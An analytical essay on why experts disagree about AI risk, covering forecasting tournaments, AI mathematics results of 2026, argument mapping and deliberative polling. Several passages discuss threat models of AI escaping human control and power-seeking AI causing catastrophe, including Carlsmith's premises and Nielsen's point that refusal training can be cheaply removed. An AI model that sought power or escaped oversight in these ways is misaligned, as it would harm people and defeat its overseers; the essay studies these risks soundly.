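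In February 2026 Byrnes said that LLMs couldn't invent new scientific paradigms. If they do, his argument implies that somebody will have made them much more consequentialist, and he expects such systems to be ruthless too. He could therefore be wrong about capability and become more worried, because the dangerous system would have come sooner.

If Omar's crux is whether governments and companies can contain Ruth's agent, its arrival would only begin the test.

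### The 2022 tournament, three years later

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters were asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One aim was to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well hold particular views about humanity's long-term survival. By September 2025, 38 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did.

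Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

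The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results came from LLMs improving faster than expected, so they aren't independent, and multiplying the ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts' view of AI progress would overstate the evidence. The support for that view is probably closer to what a single question gives.

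Participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter weren't reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. So the fact that most of the sceptics in the institute's later adversarial collaboration were superforecasters doesn't show that the worried side won.

The scores covered all 38 questions, so they weren't an entirely fair test of the experts on AI. Experts had been too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Many questions also asked about unlikely events or slow trends, so predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. A score based only on AI would be more relevant, but the four AI-related questions are too few to rank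 anyone.

More answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will depend on what Bostrom means by AGI as well as on what AI can do.

### Experts who are unsure and experts who disagree

LEAP, the institute's recurring survey, published its first results in November 2025. The panel had 339 experts, and their forecasts varied for two reasons. Each expert was unsure, and the experts disagreed with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. When variation means statistical variance, it divides like this:

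total variation = average variation within each expert's forecast + variation between the experts' central forecasts.

Suppose Ruth expects AI to assist with 30% of American working hours in 2030 and Omar expects 10%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 100. Their central forecasts each lie 10 points from their 20% midpoint, so the variance between them is also 100. Disagreement between Ruth and Omar therefore accounts for half of the total variance, roughly as it does in the panel.

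If the true figure is 20%, it will support neither of them, because it is equally far from both forecasts. If it is 45%, it will favour Ruth by about 150 to 1, assuming that their uncertainty follows a bell curve. So when experts' uncertainty is as large as the gap between their forecasts, an ordinary result may leave it unclear who was right.

Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, unlike the groups in Field's much smaller survey, so the disagreement wasn't mainly between professions. One of the panel's most widely quoted figures, the average expert's 23% chance that progress by 2030 would look most like the "rapid" scenario, is hard to interpret. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose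 "rapid" without giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

Nine months after its first survey, the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, ranks credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. This is modest evidence that events can bring forecasts together. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level while AI was improving quickly. The scale also measures only how much AI will matter, so a cure for cancer and a catastrophe could both raise the score.

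### Almost everyone too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% in September of that year.

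"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The forecasters were also close on most of the other tests, though they underestimated AI by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Forecasters may have predicted 2025 reasonably well and then underestimated how fast AI would progress in 2026. Todd thinks he went wrong by placing his early forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

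Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment. This is consistent with both Kapoor and Narayanan's view and AI 2027, which leaves the outside world mostly unchanged at this stage. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. Revenue may be a better test of the two views, because it shows how much customers are willing to pay to use AI. In the scenario, the largest company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. This is some evidence against slow adoption, though a company can sell a great deal of AI before its customers reorganise their work around it.

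### The mathematics of 2026

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by certain years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of their answers for 2040 ran from 30% to 81%.

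In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

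The 60% forecast for 2040 wasn't bad, since the panel thought success by then more likely than not. The 10% for 2027 looks much worse, but some people gave low figures for reasons other than AI's mathematical ability. The Clay rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and many of them thought this all but ruled out the early dates whatever AI could do. They also read "substantially assist" more strictly than the optimists did. An expert who expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 could therefore still have answered 5%.

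Others did doubt the capability. Several thought LLMs could never do this kind of work and that AI would need entirely new architectures. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is strong evidence against that view. Some of the optimists were right partly for the wrong reason, because they relied on a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI solved it first.

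The joint statement in Asterisk is harder to score. In it, both the AI 2027 team and Kapoor and Narayanan expected that AI in early 2029 would be unable to discover new science independently. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly contradict that expectation, because Alpöge and Claude worked together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

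Navier–Stokes is a better example. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 AI agents solving it within 88 hours. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* reports that OpenAI took up the Millennium problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. This was some help, because it is easier to search for a proof when someone else seems to have found one. The rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been using OpenAI's products in their work. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their usage had helped to improve its models.

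If mathematics counts as science, the prediction has probably failed more than two years early. People chose the problem, but they do that for doctoral students too. If science means learning about the physical world, the prediction is still open, and Kapoor and Narayanan's reason for making it holds up better, because a computer can check a proof but can't run a clinical trial. Both sides made the same prediction, so its failure doesn't settle which of them is right. It fits the AI 2027 team's expectations better, though, since they already thought AI might move faster than their median dates.

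People understood even the Navier–Stokes problem differently. Scientific American reported that the proof relies on an external force on the fluid, which the official wording allows but many experts had not pictured. It isn't clear that the method could work without such a force.

### A win and a tie at forecasting

Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). But the Cup covers many kinds of events, not just geopolitical ones, and people enter it as individuals. Luck also plays some part in who wins any contest. About four weeks before the report of the win, the leading bot had 661 points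 and the best human had 621, according to a table reproduced in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

A comparison of teams is a closer test of the prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. By this measure, the prediction still held in December 2026.

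The trend is less comfortable for Kapoor and Narayanan. The professionals' lead over the bots was:

| Season | Lead in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

These figures are consistent with both theories of forecasting. Kapoor and Narayanan think good human teams are already close to the limit set by chance, so bots should catch up with them and then stop improving. Alexander sees no such limit at the human level and expects bots to keep going. The theories differ only about what happens after bots catch up, and the change between spring and summer was far too small to show which is right. A few more seasons of results may settle it. It would also help if Kapoor and Narayanan said how large a lead they would count as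 "meaningful".

### What the sealed box would still require

The mathematical results count against the view that LLMs only rearrange what people have written. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and too rough for mathematicians to say what new ideas it contains.

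Byrnes's claim was narrower. He doubts that LLMs in a sealed box could keep building new sciences on their own discoveries for thousands of years. The systems of 2026 started with centuries of mathematics in their training data, and people told them which problems mattered. Alpöge steered Claude, and OpenAI's agents worked for less than four days. A proof also ends with a clear result that a computer can check, whereas the models in the box would have to choose which ideas to pursue without human guidance.

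Still, the results should reduce confidence in Byrnes's prediction. He thought that an LLM would struggle to work with concepts missing from its training, and a long proof may require that. Researchers could test this by removing a branch of mathematics, such as linear algebra, and everything that depends on it from the training data, then seeing whether a group of models could rebuild the subject and extend it. If the models succeeded, researchers would also need to find out how they had told good ideas from bad ones. Byrnes would count selecting ideas by their results as consequentialism, so a success could refute his prediction and still support his fear of consequentialist AI.

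### Changes of mind about danger

Some people have openly changed their minds about what AI can do. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks LLMs are close, partly because they have solved important open problems in mathematics. The AI 2027 team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. Todd admits he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. All three revisions were about capability or timing rather than the level of danger.

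Few public figures seem to have changed their minds about risk because of a particular result. The Riemann proof shows why one result may not be enough. Yudkowsky called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared it to a private company announcing it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams takes that possibility seriously, but adds that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Ruth and Omar could both accept the proof and each become more confident in the view they already held.

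Even in the adversarial collaboration, some of the concerned participants who became less worried credited the response of politicians and the public, not a change in AI's abilities.

### Why being right about AI isn't enough

Suppose Ruth and Omar both put the risk of catastrophe this century at 6%. Ruth thinks the risk is 10% if progress is rapid, while Omar thinks it is 42% but considers rapid progress much less likely than she does. If progress turns out to be rapid, their estimates will go from being equal to differing by 32 percentage points.

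Ruth and Omar agreed about the overall risk before the event and disagree sharply after it. Ruth forecast AI progress better, but that doesn't make her risk estimate of 10% more accurate than Omar's 42%, because the speed of progress was never evidence about how dangerous it would be. Events would have ended the dispute only if Ruth and Omar had already agreed about that danger.

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave AI better odds than the concerned group did of solving a famous mathematics problem by 2030. The results of 2026 suggest that the sceptics were slightly better judges of AI's mathematical ability, but they don't show that the sceptics' 0.12% estimate of existential risk is correct.

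In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median estimates as 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 2% by 2050 from LEAP's experts. When the models assumed that AI would improve faster than they expected over the next six months, their estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, although all four had done well on tests of ability. Skill at ordinary questions does not guarantee accuracy here, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow if something happened, among the remaining challenges.

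Years without a catastrophe won't settle much either. LEAP's median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If none happens, that outcome will have been 99.92% likely on the lower estimate and 99% likely on the higher one, which favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.01. The absence of a catastrophe would be strong evidence only against people who predicted near-certain disaster by a fixed date.

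People could learn more from smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance. If it happens, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of such an event by then. But most forecasters expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and people may learn little from these about whether a superintelligence would escape control.

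The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public. Someone who trusts governments to contain dangerous AI could see the order as a sign that governments will act, while someone who doesn't could point out that it came after the release.

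## What argument mapping can and cannot do

Events have left much of the dispute unresolved, but people can still look for the step in the reasoning where they disagree. An argument map, a diagram showing which claims support or attack others, can help them find it. The idea dates back to the nineteenth century, but according to *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015), it became popular only when software spared people the tedious work of redrawing the boxes.

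### How to build a map

Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* describes the method van Gelder developed at the University of Melbourne. The mapper splits an argument into single claims and puts each in a box, with the conclusion at the top. Lines connect the conclusion to the reasons for it and the objections to it, which can have reasons and objections of their own. Claims that only work together share one line. For example, "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" are a single reason for thinking that Socrates is mortal, because neither supports the conclusion without the other. Students often give each claim its own line, which wrongly implies that the argument would still work if one of them were false.

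Speakers usually leave out claims like "all humans are mortal", so the mapper adds them in square brackets. Two rules help to find them. Under the Rabbit Rule, every important term in the conclusion must also appear in each reason, so a conclusion about rabbits needs reasons that mention rabbits. Under the Holding Hands rule, every important term in a premise must also appear in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that injecting rooms would save the lives of heroin addicts in Australia because they have done so in other countries. Australia appears in the conclusion but not in the reason, so the mapper has to add that Australia is relevantly like those countries.

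Now suppose Ruth says that AI could escape human control because it will be cleverer than the people supervising it. Omar replies that it is only software, and that his office chatbot stops when he closes the window. Their map looks like this:

- AI could escape human control.
  - *Reason:* AI will be cleverer than its supervisors. [Anything cleverer than its supervisors could escape human control.]
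  - *Objection:* AI is software. [No software could escape human control.]
    - *Reason for the second claim:* Omar's office chatbot couldn't escape human control, because it stops when he closes the window. [All other software is like Omar's chatbot in this respect.]

In the last box, Omar has to write down which system he has in mind. Ruth can accept everything he says about his chatbot and reject only that box. If he asks why she expects AI to be cleverer than its supervisors, she will have to add a box too, saying that somebody will build an agent that plans over months and runs on many machines. They can then discuss two definite claims.

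But the rules exposed Omar's gap only because he mentioned the chatbot in his box. If he had written that "AI" stops when he closes the window, the words would have matched and the gap would not have shown. Twardy admits that mechanical checks can't catch a word used in two senses. His example is the argument that a crust of bread is better than nothing, nothing is better than a steak, and so a crust of bread is better than a steak. A map about AI therefore needs a stricter rule that the mapper must state, in each box, which system the claim is about, what that system can do and how freely it can act. This amounts to applying Chalmers's test for verbal disputes one box at a time.

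Mappers can also attribute assumptions to people who don't hold them. Twardy found that his students tended to make the missing premises too strong. For example, Ruth might write that Omar thinks no software could ever escape control, when he meant only the software that companies are likely to sell in the next ten years.

### Whether mapping improves reasoning

When Twardy's department at Monash University compared its students with Melbourne's, the Monash students did much worse. Twardy suspected that the difference was mostly due to van Gelder's enthusiasm for the Melbourne course, which he had designed. So Twardy taught the course, with little experience and, by his own account, rather badly at first. His class of about 135 took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the semester and improved by 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 under van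 Gelder and 0.3 in typical courses elsewhere. This makes enthusiasm a less likely explanation, although van Gelder still ran two of the nine discussion groups.

van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, reported on 232 Melbourne students who took the same test before and after twelve weeks of mapping. Their average rose from 18.8 to 22.4 out of 34. The standard deviation was 4.46, so the gain was 0.80. There was no control group. From other studies, van Gelder and his colleagues estimated that the students would have gained about 0.3 anyway, which leaves 0.5 for the course. Students who practised more also improved more, but recorded practice time explained only about a tenth of the differences between them.

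Van Gelder later pooled 26 before-and-after studies and found an average gain of 0.7, or 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. He compared this with gains of 0.34 from ordinary critical thinking courses and 0.11 from a semester at university. The 0.11 figure is generous to mapping, since his earlier paper had put the gain from a semester at 0.3. Using 0.3 instead reduces mapping's advantage over a normal semester from about 0.6 to 0.4. He also wrote that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

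*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 Princeton students who took an argument-mapping seminar with 56 who did not, many of whom had wanted a place. Both groups took logical reasoning tests from the American law school entrance exam at the start and end of the semester. On average, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. In a separate comparison, a grader who didn't know who had written each essay scored 15 essays from the seminar well above 44 from a lecture course.

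The students weren't assigned at random, and Cullen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the teaching. The seminar students spent more than five hours a week on exercises and got individual feedback, while the control group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues also cite other studies in which students took both tests, and the effect on the law school questions was a third as large as on the California test. The earlier Melbourne results relied on the California test, so they may overstate how much mapping helps.

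In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), van Gelder complained that outsiders who tried argument mapping usually got worse results because they left out most of the practice. Twardy's results suggest he is at least partly right. But if mapping works only after months of exercises, it will do little for people watching a debate about AI.

### Whether it brings opponents closer

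Better reasoning does not necessarily lead to agreement. The most relevant test is a small pilot by Cullen and Sharma, *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, which showed Americans an argument for building a wall on the Mexican border, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Among those who read the prose, opponents of the wall thought the argument less intelligent than supporters did. This difference disappeared among those who saw the map.

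Cullen and Sharma also tested a jumbled map, which looked similar but put the claims in the wrong places. Opponents of the wall rated it 3.6 for intelligence and supporters rated it 4.8, similar to the ratings for the prose, so people weren't just responding to the look of a map. Opponents' support for the wall rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale after the proper map and by 0.06 after the prose, a difference that chance could almost explain. The pilot measured many outcomes, so some of the positive results may be luck. The participants also never met anyone who disagreed with them. At most, the pilot suggests that a map can make people fairer to an argument they dislike.

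Maps have had mixed results when people build them together. Calabretta (2018), in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate*, reports an experiment in which supporters of a political party discussed electoral reform, either in an ordinary online forum or by building a shared map. Forum users produced more ideas, were more active, and thought they had worked together better. Map users made fewer self-referential arguments and were more likely to read and rate other people's posts. *The medium is the message* found half as many highly toxic posts when people organised their arguments into a shared structure. Its explanation is that people in a crowded forum exaggerate to get noticed, and have less reason to when each argument has its own place. Civility would be welcome in the dispute over AI risk, but people can be polite and still make different assumptions about what AI can do.

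A map's appearance can also mislead. *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions* (van Amelsvoort and Schilperoord, 2018) reports experiments in which participants tended to favour the side with more boxes, even when the boxes contained real arguments. Someone could therefore make a case for or against AI risk look stronger by splitting one reason into three boxes.

### Maps of AI risk

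In August 2019 the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of the claims that divided people in their field. They hoped it would help researchers find their disagreements and discuss them more productively. The diagram included capability assumptions, such as whether developers would have a reason to build agents instead of tools, whether AI would improve in a sudden jump and whether existing machine learning methods could lead to AGI. It linked these assumptions to different research programmes, showing how two researchers could favour different work because they expected different kinds of AI.

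The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which included Cottier, expanded the diagram into a much larger model and published a report on it in 2022. The model covers analogies for AI, routes to human-level machines, the speed of later progress, the goals systems might pick up in training and the ways people might lose control. It runs on software that can accept a probability for each box, so a user can change one assumption and see how the rest change.

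The first map's clearest influence was on the second. Neither publication tested whether opponents who used the map understood each other better or disagreed less. People who worked on AI safety made both maps, which served mainly to sort out disagreements among them. Someone like Kapoor or Narayanan, who thinks the main obstacles lie outside the AI, would probably want to redraw the map before putting any numbers in it. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments from podcasts. The result is also a kind of map and covers a wider range of speakers, but those speakers had no part in drawing it.

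### Six premises and two machines

The best-known map with numbers is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He begins by describing a system that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and understands what it could gain from having power over people. Omar's chatbot doesn't fit this description, so the fact that a user can close its window doesn't answer Carlsmith's argument.

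He then gives six premises and assigns each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the probabilities gives his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. The result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

His description could still fit either an LLM that has learned to act as an agent but gets most of its motives from imitating people, or brain-like AGI. The last two columns of the table show invented estimates for each. They keep Carlsmith's figures for the first, second and sixth premises, so that only the assumed system affects the result.

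| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | LLM agent | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 85% |
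| This ends in nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Total** | **5.1%** | **0.7%** | **23.5%** |

The estimates for the two machines differ by at most a factor of about five on any one premise, but the totals differ by a factor of about 32. If Omar assumed the LLM agent and Ruth the brain-like AGI, they could both answer every question reasonably and still end up far apart without knowing why.

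Several reviewers assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, and their overall estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. The exercise showed which premises each reviewer doubted, which a single probability of doom can't show. But it didn't make their estimates converge, and a reviewer's 10% for the third premise doesn't show what kind of machine the reviewer had in mind.

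### Why long chains can mislead

In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who estimate the later stages often forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the beginning, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher. Lists of stages also leave out other routes to the same result, as both groups' lists did in the adversarial collaboration.

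An unstated capability assumption can cause the same mistake. Suppose Omar accepts both columns of estimates in the table and thinks the two machines are equally likely to be the one that arrives. His overall estimate should be the average of the two totals, about 12%. But if he doesn't consider the machines separately, he will probably average his estimates for each premise. That gives 47.5%, 67.5% and 45% for the third, fourth and fifth premises, and a total of 7%.

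He goes wrong by ignoring that the third premise is also evidence about which machine has arrived. If that premise is true, the odds that the machine is brain-like AGI rise from 1:1 to 16:3. His estimate for the fourth premise should then rise to 79%, and if that premise is also true, his estimate for the fifth should rise to 65%. With these corrections he gets 12% again.

Defenders of long chains can reply that Omar's numbers were wrong but his list of premises was fine. He could have avoided the mistake by drawing a separate branch for each machine. A gut estimate of the total would depend on the same assumptions without giving anyone a way to check them. Some outcomes also require several things to happen, and the chance that all of them happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise can't put the total above 65%.

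As a check, a person can estimate the total probability directly, then estimate it again from two or three broader premises, and look for the reason if the answers differ. The map should also have a box for other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's total covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves out someone using an obedient AI to start a pandemic.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper, Lohn (2026) objects to asking for a single probability. The die described earlier has three visible sides, a star and two blanks, and someone judging by those alone would give a probability of one in three. Lohn instead gives a belief of one in six, because one side definitely has a star, and a plausibility of four in six, because four sides could have one. He wants AI experts to report how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, and how much they don't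 know.

He writes these as C, N and I, which add up to 1. Then

belief = C, plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C ÷ (C + N).

The die has C = 1/6, N = 2/6 and I = 3/6. The probability leaves out I, so it can be the same for an expert who has studied the question thoroughly and one who knows almost nothing.

Lohn applies this to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, which could share exactly the same belief:

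| Group | Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

In this case the groups should discuss why the sceptics think there is so much evidence against catastrophe, instead of arguing about the evidence for it. But the figures show only what is possible. Nobody asked the groups for them, and Lohn thinks the reasons the groups gave point to different beliefs.

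Combining experts' answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If they instead count the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method gives 4% and another gives a belief of 3% with a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming. Still, the contrast between 32% and 4% shows how much depends on whether the remainder is ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, which "15%" alone doesn't specify.

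The proposal takes little effort, since it only adds two questions to the usual one. It would also help someone like Omar say that he has seen no evidence of a catastrophe but can't rule one out. But on its own it wouldn't reveal which system he had in mind. His evidence against a catastrophe might all come from his chatbot, and if so, he should count most of it as ignorance when judging Ruth's agent. Asking him for the three numbers separately for each system would reveal this.

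### Boxes that may have to stay empty

Even a perfectly clear map might not settle the argument. The physicist Michael Nielsen believes superintelligence poses a serious risk, but doubts that anyone can make an airtight case for or against that view. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives three reasons:

- The most convincing argument would describe a detailed route to extinction, but publishing such a route could help someone follow it.
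- A strong enough argument would make people act to prevent the disaster, so the prediction might not come true.
- If people can work out every step of a route, following it doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

He thinks these obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real. They also make it hard to prove that AI is safe, because critics can't refute a route that nobody has described. In his view, this is partly why people fall back on what their friends believe.

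The first obstacle is serious for weapons, where a responsible mapper would leave some boxes empty. It matters much less for claims about how AI systems behave, since researchers can publish experiments like the one on o3 without explaining how to cause a catastrophe. Stating a warning as a conditional deals with the second obstacle. Christiano's warning about building superintelligence "without more robust alignment" could still be right if people heeded it. The third obstacle limits what people can describe, but they can still predict some outcomes without the details, as a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play.

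Nielsen also found a disagreement that isn't about AI. He asks people to imagine an all-knowing oracle and guess whether it could give a bright teenager a cheap, simple recipe for destroying the world. Many people can't conceive of such a recipe, but quite a few of the imaginative scientists he has talked to find it plausible. If one exists, the remaining questions are whether AI could find it, whether safeguards would keep it from people, and whether anyone would use it. Two people who agree about everything AI can do could still disagree about the risk because they answered the oracle question differently. An argument map containing only claims about AI would leave out this disagreement.

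In his talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) attributed the expert disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. He began by stating his own, asking the audience to suppose that somebody had already built AI that outperformed people at virtually every cognitive task and could act in the physical world, whether or not it was an LLM. He then described a doomsday cult asking such a system for a biological weapon, and answered sceptics' objections one at a time. One objection was that developers would train the AI to refuse. He replied that other people could cheaply remove that training. He thought the best objection was that institutions would respond to smaller problems along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. He expects this to work in the short term, but fears that AI will eventually improve too quickly for institutions to keep up.

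The talk is close to an argument map in prose, and its opening explicitly describes the AI system it assumes. Critics can't refute it by saying that today's chatbots are too weak or that superintelligence is decades away, because neither claim contradicts anything on the map. But a sceptic who thinks nobody will ever build such a system can accept the whole map and remain unworried.

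## What structured discussion changes

An argument map can show two people where they disagree, but it can't make them discuss it. Deliberation brings people together to talk through a question with balanced information and usually a moderator. In the Toronto stage debate, four speakers tried to win over an audience that had chosen to come, and the audience listened and voted. A deliberative poll, by contrast, has no winner, and its organisers recruit a representative sample of the public. They give everyone the same briefing and divide them into small groups, which question experts who disagree with one another. Participants answer the same survey before and after.

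The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method's goal as finding out what the public would think about an issue if people had more time and resources to consider it.

### One poll, step by step

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a deliberative poll that Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. It worked like this:

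1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would answer the surveys without discussing anything.
2. Participants received background material on 38 proposals, such as letting chatbots use a person's past conversations, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had checked the material.
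3. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software acted as the moderator. It managed the queue to speak, encouraged quiet people to join in, intervened if anyone was rude, and moved the group through the agenda.
4. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions that everyone attended. Small groups and expert sessions alternated.
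5. Afterwards, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group completed a second survey.

The control group matters because people's opinions may change over a few weeks anyway. For each proposal,

effect of the poll = change in participants' average rating − change in the control group's average rating.

The largest effect was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points relative to the control group. Average ratings for most proposals were between 4 and 8, so this is a substantial change. But most opinions didn't change detectably. Of the 38 proposals, the effect was statistically significant for eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two significant results per country, so the American result is weak evidence that the discussions changed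 anything.

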